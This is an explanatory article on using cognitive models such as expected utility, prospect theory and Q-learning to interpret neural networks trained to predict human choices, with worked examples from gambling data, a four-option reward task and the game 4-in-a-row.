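# Explaining neural predictors of human choice with cognitive models

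## What does it mean to explain a choice-predicting network with a cognitive model?

A neural choice predictor is a neural network trained on records of human decisions to output the probability of each option in a new decision. A cognitive model also predicts choices, but it uses an explicit formula or procedure for how people decide, with a few parameters that each have a psychological or economic meaning. Cognitive models usually have fewer than 20 parameters, while deep networks have thousands to billions (Ma and Peters, 2020, *A neural network walks into a lab*). Given enough data, the networks often predict better, but their parameters have no psychological meaning. Several research groups have therefore used cognitive models to interpret the networks, but it is not obvious whether such an interpretation explains the network, the people whose choices it learned from, or both.

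For a choice between a sure $50 and a 60% chance of $100 (otherwise nothing), the simplest theory multiplies each option's payoffs by their probabilities and adds up the results. The gamble's expected value is $60, so the theory predicts that people will gamble. Suppose, though, that 66 of 100 people take the $50, and that a network trained on thousands of similar choices outputs 0.65 for the sure option (both figures are invented). The network's prediction is nearly right, unlike the theory's, but it doesn't explain why most people took the $50. They might dislike risk, distrust the stated 60%, or simply like a guaranteed round sum, and 0.65 is equally consistent with all three explanations.

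### From a theory to a probability

Expected utility theory repairs the simple theory by separating money from what money is worth to a person. The worth of an outcome is its utility, u(x), and the value of an option A is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ) × pᵢ

If utility grows with the square root of the payoff, the sure $50 has a value of √50 ≈ 7.07, while the gamble has a value of 0.6 × √100 = 6. The sure option now has the higher value because the second $50 adds less utility than the first.

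This still yields only a ranking, and 34 of the 100 people went the other way. To get from values to frequencies, modellers commonly use the softmax choice rule, on which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(A) = exp(ηV(A)) / [exp(ηV(A)) + exp(ηV(B))]

The parameter η (eta) sets how strictly choices follow values. At η = 0, people are equally likely to choose either option, and at very large η they almost always choose the one with the higher value. With η = 1, the probability of choosing the sure $50 in the example is exp(7.07) / [exp(7.07) + exp(6)] ≈ 0.74.

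That is somewhat higher than 0.66, and η = 1 was an arbitrary choice. Maximum likelihood fitting replaces it with the value that makes the observed answers most probable. If p is the model's probability for the sure option, the log-likelihood of the 100 answers is 66 ln p + 34 ln(1 − p). It equals −65.9 at η = 1 and reaches its maximum of −64.1 at η ≈ 0.62, where p is 0.66. Expected value theory cannot produce 0.66, because the gamble has the higher expected value, so every positive η gives the sure option a probability below one half. But one choice problem cannot show which utility curve is right, since a different curve with a different η would fit 0.66 just as exactly. Distinguishing them takes more problems, which is one reason Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices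 on 9,831 pairs of gambles.

A flexible enough model can also fit the noise in its data, so researchers score models on decisions not used for fitting. Peterson and colleagues fitted their models to roughly 9,000 problems and tested them on about 1,000 others. Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, instead held out people, training a network on 80% of the participants in a reward-learning task and testing it on the remaining 20%. Success on this kind of test shows that the network can predict the choices of new people doing the same task, but not how well it would do on a new task.

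Even a perfect model would miss some held-out answers. If 66 of 100 people take the $50 and a model sees only the two options, its best guess is right 66 times in 100. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) defines the noise ceiling as the best prediction achievable on a dataset given the irreducible randomness in people's responses. When many people face the same problem, researchers can estimate the ceiling by counting their answers. When situations rarely recur, they use a network. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, did this for 4-in-a-row, a board game with about 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions. They trained 25 networks of increasing size on millions of games until more size stopped improving predictions. The largest picked the human move 41.71% of the time, which may be close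 to the noise ceiling.

A plateau in networks' scores can mark the limit of a training method rather than the limit of how predictable people are. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned language models on choices from 160 psychological experiments. Eight models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scored almost identically on new participants in those experiments, with average errors (negative log-likelihood per choice, lower being better) between 0.509 and 0.537. On 18 experiments outside the training set, the errors ran from 0.788 to 1.033. Oh and Gobet conclude that such a network gives a trustworthy ceiling for the kinds of experiment it was trained on and an unvalidated one elsewhere. Calling the ceiling trustworthy seems generous even for the kinds of experiment in the training set. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) reports that a small model called CORE predicted held-out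 choices better than Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on human behaviour, in 47 of 62 studies. Centaur's score in those 47 studies was evidently below the ceiling, so a network's score is best read as a lower bound on how much of people's behaviour is predictable.

### Three procedures that are easy to confuse

One can fit the cognitive model to the network's outputs. In the gambling example, a researcher would get the network's probabilities for a few thousand gambles and choose the utility curve and η that best reproduce them, without using any human answers. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They asked each model to choose which of eight phrases a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's cake that the speaker privately rates at one star out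 of five. They then fitted an existing model of polite speech to the counts of chosen phrases. In that model, a softmax rule selects phrases by a weighted sum of being informative, being kind and giving the desired impression of one's own priorities. The fitted weights describe how each language model trades off these goals. On held-out responses, they gave an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for weights drawn at random. This shows that the weights carry information about the language models, but beating random weights is little evidence that politeness theory is the best description of them.

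This procedure is convenient because a network can predict choices in any number of problems, including ones that nobody has given to people. But because the cognitive model is fitted to the network's predictions, the conclusions are about the network. If the network has learned something false about people, a cognitive model that fits it well will reproduce the error.

A different procedure fits the cognitive model and the network separately to the same human data, rather than tuning the model to imitate the network, and then compares their predictions case by case. Where the network predicts people well and the cognitive model does not, the model is missing a regularity in their behaviour. Where both fail, the cause may be noise. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) named the repeated use of such comparisons to improve a model,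 and Kuperwajs and colleagues applied the idea to 4-in-a-row. Their planning model trailed the best network by about 0.30 in log-likelihood per move. They derived three extensions to the model from positions where the network was right and the model was wrong. One of these, which changed how the model weighs defence, recovered about 0.03, a tenth of the gap. The comparison can locate a failure quite precisely, but a person still has to think of the missing principle, and the first good idea may close little of the gap.

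Peterson and colleagues instead built the theory into the network's architecture. In their version of expected utility theory, a neural network learns the utility curve from data, and the rest of the architecture is fixed to multiply the learned utilities by the stated probabilities, sum the products and pass the sums through a softmax. Researchers can plot the learned curve and inspect it directly, so nothing is left to interpret afterwards. The procedure also tests a whole family of theories at once. The model with the learned curve correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred in 81.41% of problems, while a network free to combine the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles in any way did so in 84.81%. If training found something close to the best possible curve, no other utility function will close that gap, so it must come from the assumptions that all expected utility theories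 share.

Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, point out that a theory which shares the assumptions an unconstrained network has learned will perform about as well as the network. But equal performance doesn't establish that the theory shares those assumptions, since two models can be equally accurate while making errors on different problems. Finding out whether they agree requires comparing their predictions directly.

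Reichman and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a good predictor can always be turned into a readable theory. Suppose people buy a car when it has at least a certain number of the features they care about, and each feature either counts or does not. Finding the list of features that count is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case, even though finding weights of any size that fit the same choices is computationally easy. This is a worst-case result, and the problem may be easier with real choice data. Still, failure to extract a simple theory from a network is weak evidence that no simple theory exists.

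### Accuracy and fidelity

The procedures answer to different standards. Accuracy is how well a model predicts what people chose. Fidelity is how closely a cognitive model matches the network's predictions, whether or not the network is right about people; *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) draws the same distinction for interpretable models in general. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the lack of fidelity between a simple model g and a network f as the average squared difference between their probabilities:

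D = E[(g(X) − f(X))²]

The average depends on the set of cases X over which it is taken. Burger fitted simple models around particular inputs of a classifier and found a disagreement of 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the inputs the models were supposed to explain.

A theory can do very well on this measure and still be inaccurate. Suppose a network was trained only on choices between gains and learned that people tend to prefer certainty. A researcher then gives it choices between losses, where people often prefer to gamble, and fits a theory in which everyone tends to prefer certainty. The numbers below are invented and show the probability of taking the sure loss.

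| Choice | People | Network | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose $50, or a 60% chance of losing $100 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Lose $20, or a 50% chance of losing $50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Lose $80, or a 90% chance of losing $100 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The theory describes the network very well, with an average squared distance of 0.0003 from its predictions. But the theory's average squared distance from the human data is 0.103, which is worse than the 0.024 that a model would get by answering 0.5 every time.

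Real data show a milder version. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in actual costs. The linear model accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but only 67% of the variation in costs. The 8% it missed contained whatever made the network more accurate than a linear model. A second linear model, fitted directly to the costs, accounted for 78% of their variation, so the first one did worse because it was fitted to the network instead of the costs.

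Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, gives some reason to think the trouble can remain even when the network is accurate. Xie wrote a program that chooses repeatedly among four options with drifting rewards, so that the true process behind the choices was known, and trained networks to predict its choices. In the condition where rewards alone drove the program's preferences, a fine-tuned LLaMA language model had an error of 0.392, close to the 0.356 of the true process. Xie then swapped in another simulated participant's rewards and left the past choices as they were. The true process's error rose by 2.067 and LLaMA's by only 0.194. Past choices contain information about past rewards, so a network can rely on the choices and make little use of the rewards themselves. A cognitive model with high fidelity to this LLaMA would presumably describe a chooser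 on whom rewards have little effect, which would be false of the program that made the choices.

### Two meanings of "probe"

A cognitive model acts as a probe of a network when researchers characterise the network's outputs by comparing them with the model. In machine learning, "probe" more often means a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations, the numbers its units produce on the way to an output, to see whether some property of the input can be recovered from them. This usage goes back at least to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts such classifiers among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks.

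For the gambling network, a probing classifier might try to predict from the activations whether the larger prize exceeds $80. If it succeeds, the information is present, but Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the network need not use that information in its predictions. A cognitive model, by contrast, requires no access to activations, and if raising the prize from $100 to $120 changes the network's output, the prize certainly matters to that output. But a cognitive model will give the same description of two networks that compute the same probabilities in quite different ways.

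### Why a reward model is a choice predictor

Developers of language models also train a network called a reward model on human comparisons between pairs of responses to the same prompt. It gives each response a score, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the standard version uses the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a person prefers response A, with score rA, to response B, with score rB, is exp(rA) / [exp(rA) + exp(rB)]. This is the softmax rule for two options, with scores as the values and η set to 1. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(rA) gives the usual form, P(A over B) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB))). A response that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73% of comparisons. Only the difference enters the formula,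 so a single score can't be interpreted by itself, which matters for any audit. Developers fit the network by the familiar method of maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A reward model is therefore a neural choice predictor, trained on human decisions to output the probability of each option, but its options are pieces of text rather than the sums of money in the earlier examples.

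## How can cognitive models show what strategy a network has learned?

Games in which people repeatedly choose among a few options for points are a much easier place to start explaining a choice predictor than text, because there are few precise rival theories of why somebody prefers one written answer to another. Fintz and colleagues used existing records of such a game, which 965 people played online for up to 150 rounds. In each round, a player had four seconds to open one of four doors and then saw how many points it gave. The number of points behind each door drifted slowly between 1 and 98, so the best door early on could be a poor one later, and players had to keep checking the others.

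Their network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. It receives a player's last four choices and the points each one earned, and outputs a probability for each door. Longer histories raised its accuracy slightly, but Fintz and colleagues used four rounds because short sequences are easier to analyse. The network correctly predicted 72.3% of choices by players held out from training.

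To find out what it had learned, they compared it with two simpler models of the same players. One was Q-learning, a standard account of learning from reward. It keeps an estimate Q of what each door pays, and after each round it moves the estimate for the chosen door, a, part of the way towards the reward r that the player has just received:

Qₜ₊₁(a) = Qₜ(a) + α[rₜ − Qₜ(a)]

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the latest reward replaces the old estimate completely, and at α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way. The estimates for the other three doors stay where they were, and all four start at 50. A softmax then turns the estimates into probabilities, with η again setting how strictly choices follow values:

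Pₜ(a) = exp(ηQₜ(a)) / Σᵢ exp(ηQₜ(i))

Nothing except past points enters these equations, so they describe a player who cares only about points. Q-learning predicted 68.2% of choices.

The other model was a second LSTM, which Fintz and colleagues trained on the same sequences of choices with the rewards removed. This reward-blind model predicted 69.9% of choices, slightly more than Q-learning. Past choices are informative even without the rewards because players who find a good door tend to stay there. If a player has chosen door 1 four times in a row, the fifth choice will probably be door 1 too.

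These scores don't show which strategy the network learned. When one door was clearly best, people kept choosing it, so seeking points and repeating a habit led to the same predictions and every model predicted well. The network's lead over Q-learning was largest when the doors gave similar numbers of points. Perhaps it had learned that people fall back on habits in those periods, such as trying the doors in order, but it might also have made better use of the points.

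### Cases on which the theories disagree

Fintz and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by inventing short histories and giving them to all three trained models. Each history combined a pattern of choices (the same door four times, two doors in alternation, or four different doors) with a pattern of rewards (constant, rising or falling). The two simple models make different predictions for some of these combinations. For example, if a player has opened door 1 four times while its payoff fell from 80 to 20, the model based on points predicts that the player will switch doors, while the model based on habit predicts that the player will open door 1 again.

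The table gives the published predictions for three histories, as probabilities of doors 1 to 4, with distances calculated from them.

| Choices; rewards | Q-learning | Reward-blind model | Network | Distance from network to Q-learning | Distance from network to reward-blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1-1-1; 40-40-40-40 | 0.18, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.78, 0.14, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.77, 0.12, 0.07, 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.006 |
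| 1-1-1-1; 80-60-40-20 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.78, 0.14, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.11, 0.32, 0.45, 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.23 |
| 1-2-3-4; 80-60-40-20 | 0.50, 0.27, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.80, 0.17, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The distance is a version of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two predictions P and R, the KL divergence is the sum of P(a) ln[P(a)/R(a)] over the options. It is zero when the predictions are identical, and it becomes very large when R gives almost no probability to an option that P makes likely. Swapping P and R changes its value, so Fintz and colleagues averaged the two directions:

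D(P, R) = ½ Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/R(a)] + ½ Σ R(a) ln[R(a)/P(a)]

This simplifies to ½ Σ [P(a) − R(a)] ln[P(a)/R(a)]. For the network and Q-learning in the top row, door 1 contributes (0.77 − 0.18) × ln(0.77/0.18) ≈ 0.86 to the sum, and the other doors contribute 0.12, 0.27 and 0.44. The total is 1.69, so the distance is half of that, 0.84. Some definitions leave out the halves, which doubles every distance but doesn't change which model is closer.

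With constant rewards of 40, the network's prediction is almost identical to the reward-blind model's. With falling rewards, it is much closer to Q-learning's, and both predictions give about a 0.1 chance of staying. The case in the bottom row is uninformative because door 1 paid the most and is also the next door in the cycle, so both simple models favour it, and the network's prediction is equally far from each. An audit of a reward model would also need test cases where the candidate explanations make different predictions.

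Fintz and colleagues concluded from the full set of histories that the network had learned a mixture of two strategies. It follows rewards when they point to a clearly best door, and it continues the pattern of choices when they don't. The researchers inferred that the players were mixing these strategies too.

### How far the distances support that conclusion

The top row is weaker evidence than a comparison of 0.006 with 0.84 suggests. A learning rate of about 0.74 and an η of about 0.042 reproduce the published Q-learning predictions. With those values, four rewards of 40 lower the estimate for door 1 from 50 to 42.6, then 40.7, 40.2 and 40.0. The other doors keep their starting value of 50 because nobody has opened them in the invented history, so Q-learning predicts a switch. In the real game, a player who keeps opening a door that gives 40 has probably found that the others give less.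 The network could have learned this, since its training sequences came from all stages of the game. Its prediction would then depend indirectly on rewards from before the four rounds, much as Xie's simulations suggested that networks can rely on past choices in place of rewards. However, the starting values can't explain the whole difference. Even if the other three estimates were zero, Q-learning would give door 1 a probability of only 0.64, well below the network's 0.77.

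A more serious problem is that this version of Q-learning had no way to express a simple tendency to repeat the last choice. Modellers often add one as a bonus κ for the option chosen in the previous round:

P(a) ∝ exp(η[Q(a) + c(a)]), where c(a) = κ for the last choice and 0 for the others

Suppose α stays at 0.74, η rises to 0.25 and κ is 19 points. The probability of staying at door 1 is then 0.76 after constant rewards of 40 and 0.10 after rewards falling from 80 to 20, against the network's 0.77 and 0.11. Two adjustable parameters can easily match two numbers, but the same values also give more than 0.99 after rewards of 20-30-70-80, where the network gives 0.99. A single theory, in which people favor doors that have given more points and are somewhat reluctant to switch, therefore accounts for the network's predictions after all three histories, so these provide no reason to think that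 the network changes strategy between them.

The better evidence for habits comes from the histories with several doors. After the choices 1-2-1-2 with constant rewards of 40, the network gives door 1 a probability of 0.74 and door 2 only 0.07, so it predicts that the alternation will continue. Q-learning with the repetition bonus instead gives door 2 a probability of 0.84. After 1-2-3-4 with constant rewards, the network favours a return to door 1, while Q-learning with the bonus strongly favours door 4. A tendency to continue patterns, but not a tendency to repeat the last choice, would explain the network's predictions in both cases.

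Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, collected 617,871 new choices from 862 people on the same kind of task. The best of the 48 Q-learning variants they compared included both a repetition term and gradual forgetting. It predicted 60.6% of the choices of new participants, against 68.3% for a recurrent network, so the missing repetition term is unlikely to fully explain the network's lead in the earlier study. Replacing the best variant's equations with small neural networks, while keeping its structure, raised the score only to 60.8%. People cycled through all four options about twice as often as this flexible version did (5.37 times against 2.68) and also stayed longer with a single option (6.9 rounds against 4.5). This supports the claim that people's choices contain patterns spanning several rounds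 that Q-learning misses.

Eckstein and colleagues also found that people were more likely to repeat a choice whose reward had just gone up, as if they expected the rise to continue. This casts doubt on how Fintz and colleagues read the histories with rising rewards. When a player had opened one door four times and its payoff had risen, their network predicted another visit even if the latest reward was low, as in 10-20-30-40. They took this as a sign that the network was relying less on the reward amounts. But a network that had learned to follow trends would be using the amounts, in a way that neither simple model can represent. Comparing the network's predictions after 10-20-30-40 and 80-60-50-40, both at door 1, could test this. The reward-blind model makes the same prediction for both. Q-learning, with the learning rate above, ends with an estimate of 36.7 in the rising case and 43.5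 in the falling one, so it makes staying a little more likely after the fall. A player who follows trends would be more likely to stay after the rise.

It is also unclear what similarity to the reward-blind model means. Fintz and colleagues sensibly used a second LSTM for this model, so any difference between the two networks should come from the rewards and not the architecture. They treat it as a model of habit because it continued the pattern in over 94% of the invented sequences. But it is still a network with no psychological parameters, and it learned from the choices of people who could see their points, so its predictions also reflect any patterns that reward-seeking left in those choices.

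Networks can develop a tendency to repeat choices even when they are trained only to earn points. In *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) trained networks to maximise reward on a four-option task, without using any human choices. They then fitted 21 cognitive models to the choices of both the networks and people. The networks earned about as much as people did but switched options in only 14.5% of rounds, against 31.5% for people. Their typical repetition bonus was also larger, at 16.6 points against 9.7. Tuzsus and colleagues note that omitting this bonus from a model can distort its other parameters, and in particular can make people look less inclined to explore uncertain options than they are.

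Differences between players also make these results harder to interpret. Fintz and colleagues say in one place that they fitted Q-learning with a single α and η for the whole population, and in another that they fitted it separately for each participant. The predictions for the invented histories came from the population-wide values. If the 68.2% did too, part of the network's lead may come from distinguishing between players, because four choices already give some idea of whether somebody switches often. Eckstein and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own networks, although their additional analyses suggest that it does not explain their main results. This matters for the conclusion about mixed strategies, because a population in which some people chase points and others follow patterns could produce much the same network as one in which everybody does both.

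Finally, the players in both datasets earned no extra money for winning more points, and bored players might well fall into patterns. Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, used a similar task with a monetary payout. Their best model of 31 men's choices still included a repetition bonus. Tuzsus and colleagues reanalysed part of these data and found that a bonus based on more than just the last choice fitted even better. Repetition is therefore not just a result of playing without a payout. It is less clear whether paid players cycle through the options as often as unpaid ones, because a repetition bonus doesn't measure cycling.

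### Networks small enough to read

Making the network small enough to plot its memory avoids some of these problems. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained networks with as few as one to four units on the choices of individual animals and people. With two options and one unit, the network retains only a single number about the past, which can be written as the log odds of choosing option A over option B, L = ln[P(A)/P(B)]. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in L after each kind of outcome against the current value of L. Where the change is zero, that outcome leaves the network's preference as it is.

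Different theories produce different plots. In Q-learning, repeated failure pulls the preference towards indifference. In a Bayesian model in which one option is always better, failure with A pushes the preference towards B because it is evidence that B is the better option. The plot for a network trained on one monkey's choices looked like Q-learning in this respect. Its lines were also curved where the standard theory has straight ones, which indicates that the learning rate depends on how strong the animal's preference already is.

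With two units, the same approach uncovered a rule that the researchers had not built into any of their classical models. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option moved towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero:

Q(chosen) ← Q(chosen) + α₀[Q(other) − Q(chosen)]

Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a Q-learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices better than models with ordinary forgetting and almost as well as the two-unit network. This is a stronger test than measuring which of two existing theories is closer, because the proposed explanation has to predict the original behaviour by itself.

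Small networks, however, needed 500 to 3,000 choices per subject to outperform the classical models, while a typical human participant makes 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this requirement by first training a large network on data from all subjects, then training a small one to reproduce its probabilities for one subject. With this method, 350 choices were enough for one mouse, but the small network can also reproduce the large network's mistakes.

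Ji-An and colleagues also analysed 918 players from the dataset that Fintz and colleagues had used. Networks with two to four units predicted these players better than classical models that track the same number of quantities, but networks with 5 to 20 units predicted them best. A 20-dimensional plot is unreadable, so even the tiny-network approach required a simplified description of each player's network. Ji-An and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how the preference for each door changes with the latest reward and the current preferences. They found that a reward from one door sometimes lowers the value of the others, which standard Q-learning does not allow.

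A more recent alternative searches for readable models without interpreting a network. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, used a language model to write and revise short computer programs that predict choices, selecting them first for accuracy and then for simplicity. For people choosing among four options, the programs suggested a rule in which the latest reward replaces the old estimate for the chosen option, while the estimates for the others move gradually towards the recent average reward. A high reward two or three rounds ago should therefore make people more likely to switch, because it has raised the estimates for the other options and no longer affects the estimate for the current one. Q-learning predicts the opposite. Kasenberg and colleagues then found the pattern predicted by the rule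 in the data. The rule might also explain why people favour options whose rewards have just risen, without assuming that people expect the rise to continue.

### Working from disagreements in real play

Researchers can invent informative cases by hand for the four-door game because its inputs are simple. This is much harder for 4-in-a-row, which has an enormous number of positions, so Kuperwajs and colleagues found cases by looking at where their network and their planning model disagreed. The planning model scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as three pieces in a row, and then looks ahead from the most promising moves while discarding branches with low scores. It predicted 34.88% of human moves in the test games, about seven percentage points fewer than the network.

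The planning model favoured a different move from the player's in about 2.7 million positions. Many of these players' moves were slips, such as overlooking an immediate win, which the network also often failed to predict. Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore ranked positions by the KL divergence between the network's prediction and the planning model's, rather than studying every error, and looked for common features among the positions with the largest divergences. The network's probabilities are a better guide to what people usually do than one player's move, because the network pools information from millions of similar positions.

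The defensive change that closed a tenth of the gap addressed positions where the planning model failed to block an opponent who was about to win, a mistake that people and the network seldom made. The model scored attacking moves so highly that its pruning step discarded the necessary defensive move before looking ahead from it. Kuperwajs and colleagues added a weight for immediate threats, which kept these moves in the search. Adding a preference for opening in the corners, especially the upper left, produced a smaller improvement, although this preference has no strategic purpose.

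Kuperwajs and colleagues' remaining idea came from positions where players seemed to build or block rows that had no room left to become four. When they added these "phantom features" to the model, those positions disappeared from the list of large disagreements, so checking only those positions would have made the change look successful. But the new model predicted held-out moves slightly worse than the version with only the corner and defence changes, so they concluded that they had no evidence that people use such features.

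## What did networks reveal about theories of gambling and strategic play?

Theories of gambling go back almost 300 years, so researchers had many more to compare with a network than they did for the four-door game or 4-in-a-row. But they had too little data to separate theories that mostly agree. Influential studies used a few dozen choice problems, and the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. Peterson and colleagues used their 9,831 problems, a public dataset called choices13k, to find out which of the theories' shared assumptions were wrong.

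In each problem, participants chose between two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities, and their payment depended on one randomly selected choice. Peterson and colleagues treated a theory as any function that takes in the two gambles and gives the probability of choosing gamble A. They grouped these functions into classes, starting with a very restrictive one and dropping an assumption at each step.

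| Class | Formula | Assumption dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | V(A) = Σ xᵢpᵢ | (starting point) |
| Expected utility | V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ)pᵢ | Money is worth its face value |
| Prospect theory | V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ)π(pᵢ) | People take probabilities at face value |
| Value-based | V(A) = f(xA, pA) | A gamble's value is a sum of products |
| Context-dependent | P(A) = g(xA, pA, xB, pB) | A gamble's value doesn't depend on the other gamble |

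In the first four classes, a softmax turns the values of the two gambles into probabilities, while in the last, an unconstrained network outputs the probability directly. Each class contains the ones above it. For example, expected utility with u(x) = x is expected value. If the best function in a class predicts new problems better than the best function in the class above, the assumption that the lower class drops was reducing accuracy.

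### Learning the curves

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, adds a probability weighting function π. If π(0.05) = 0.12, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.12 rather than 0.05. The theory also usually includes loss aversion, which means that the utility curve is steeper for losses than for gains, so losing $50 matters more than winning $50.

Theorists normally choose a formula for u, such as the square root, and fit a parameter or two. Peterson and colleagues instead used a small network that takes in one payoff and outputs its utility. The same network handles every payoff in both gambles, so it represents a single curve. In the earlier choice between a sure $50 and a 60% chance of $100, the square-root curve with η = 1 gave the sure option too high a probability (0.74 instead of 0.66). Training calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights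 would affect the squared error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. For a network with the same curve, this would lower the utility of $50 relative to that of $100. It would also shift the utilities of nearby payoffs, because the network's output changes smoothly. After training on thousands of problems, the researchers could enter payoffs one by one and plot the curve. A second small network, which takes in a probability, learned π in the same way.

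The learned utility curve looked much like the ones theorists had proposed. Each extra dollar added less utility than the one before, and the curve was asymmetric between gains and losses. The learned weighting function gave extra weight to low and medium probabilities, but much less than in most applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems. With enough data, the learned curves predicted choices better than any of the published formulas, even though their shapes were familiar.

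Prospect theory with both learned functions predicted the majority's choice in 82.33% of problems, compared with 81.41% for expected utility theory. Adding the weighting function therefore gave about nine more correct predictions on the roughly 1,000 test problems. This measure is crude because it counts a prediction of 0.51 the same as one of 0.95, and the researchers relied mainly on squared error to compare models.

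Many economists now prefer a later version, cumulative prospect theory, which fixes a flaw in the original. Suppose π(0.10) = 0.20 and π(0.05) = 0.12. A 10% chance of $100 then gets a weight of 0.20. Splitting it into a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99 raises the total weight to 0.24, so the original theory assigns a higher value to a gamble that is plainly worse. The cumulative version prevents this by ranking the payoffs. It gives $100 a weight of π(0.05) = 0.12 and $99 a weight of only π(0.10) − π(0.05) = 0.08, so the total stays at 0.20. When Peterson and colleagues trained both versions on amounts of data typical of earlier studies, the cumulative version predicted better, but with the full dataset it predicted slightly worse, so its popularity may be partly due to the small size of earlier experiments.

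Dropping the assumptions that all these theories share improved predictions more. A network that valued each gamble separately, but could combine payoffs and probabilities in any way, improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory had improved on expected utility. Letting the network take in both gambles at once brought the largest improvement, and it then predicted 84.81% of majority choices. The first four classes cannot represent one gamble influencing the value of the other, and neither can a reward model that scores each response separately.

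### What the context does

An unconstrained network can show that context matters, but not how. Peterson and colleagues therefore put some of the old structure back. They kept the products and the sum, but let the two curves vary with information about the problem, c₁ and c₂:

V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ, c₁)π(pᵢ, c₂)

Predictions barely improved when c₁ contained only the gamble's own payoffs, but improved markedly when it also contained the other gamble's payoffs. Adding the probabilities of both gambles to c₂ helped only a little more. Most of the context effect therefore seems to come from the other gamble's payoffs.

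However, the context may affect how easily people compare gambles rather than how much they value them. If the context doubles every utility, the values of both gambles double, and the softmax gives the same probabilities as it would if η had doubled instead. A utility curve that stretches and shrinks from problem to problem can therefore describe people whose values stay the same but who find some pairs of gambles easier to compare. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) develops a model of this kind, in which difficult tradeoffs make choices noisier. The model captures most of the predictable variation in choices between lotteries, judged against flexible models trained on the same problems. The network's advantage is good evidence against a fixed utility curve with a fixed η, but much weaker evidence that the value people place on a gamble changes with the alternative.

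To find a simpler theory, Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems on which the predictions of expected utility theory and the network differed most. Many involved dominated gambles, where every payoff of one option is worse than every payoff of the other. Others offered a choice between a likely loss and a highly uncertain gamble.

The softmax helps explain the difficulty with dominated gambles. Suppose one option pays $12 or $11 with equal chances and the other pays $10 or $9. The first is obviously better, but the expected values differ by only $2, so with u(x) = x and η = 0.1 the theory predicts that it is chosen with a probability of just 0.55. A larger η would correct this, but would make the predictions too extreme for problems that divide people.

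### The mixture of theories

Peterson and colleagues' new model, the mixture of theories, treats dominated gambles as a special case. It skips the calculation of values and predicts a fixed probability, learned from the data, that people choose the dominated option. For every other problem, it blends two utility curves and two weighting functions:

u(x) = w·u₁(x) + (1 − w)·u₂(x)

π(p) = v·π₁(p) + (1 − v)·π₂(p)

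Two further networks take both gambles as input and output the mixing weights w and v, which lie between 0 and 1. The model learns these weights together with the utility curves and probability weighting functions. One utility curve was symmetric between gains and losses, and the other showed loss aversion. One weighting function was linear, and the other overweighted low probabilities.

For example, suppose gamble A offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $40, and option B is a sure $3. To keep the arithmetic simple, let u₁(x) = x, and let u₂ be the same except that it doubles losses. Let π₁(p) = p, and let π₂ turn 0.1 into 0.2 and 0.9 into 0.8. If the networks output w = 0.6 and v = 0.5 for this pair (all of these values are invented), the calculation is:

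- u(−40) = 0.6 × (−40) + 0.4 × (−80) = −56
- π(0.1) = 0.15 and π(0.9) = 0.85
- V(A) = 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−56) = 0.1

The sure $3 has a value of 3, so with η = 0.3 the model gives A a probability of about 0.30. Expected value theory with the same η would give A a probability of 0.65, because A is worth $5 on average.

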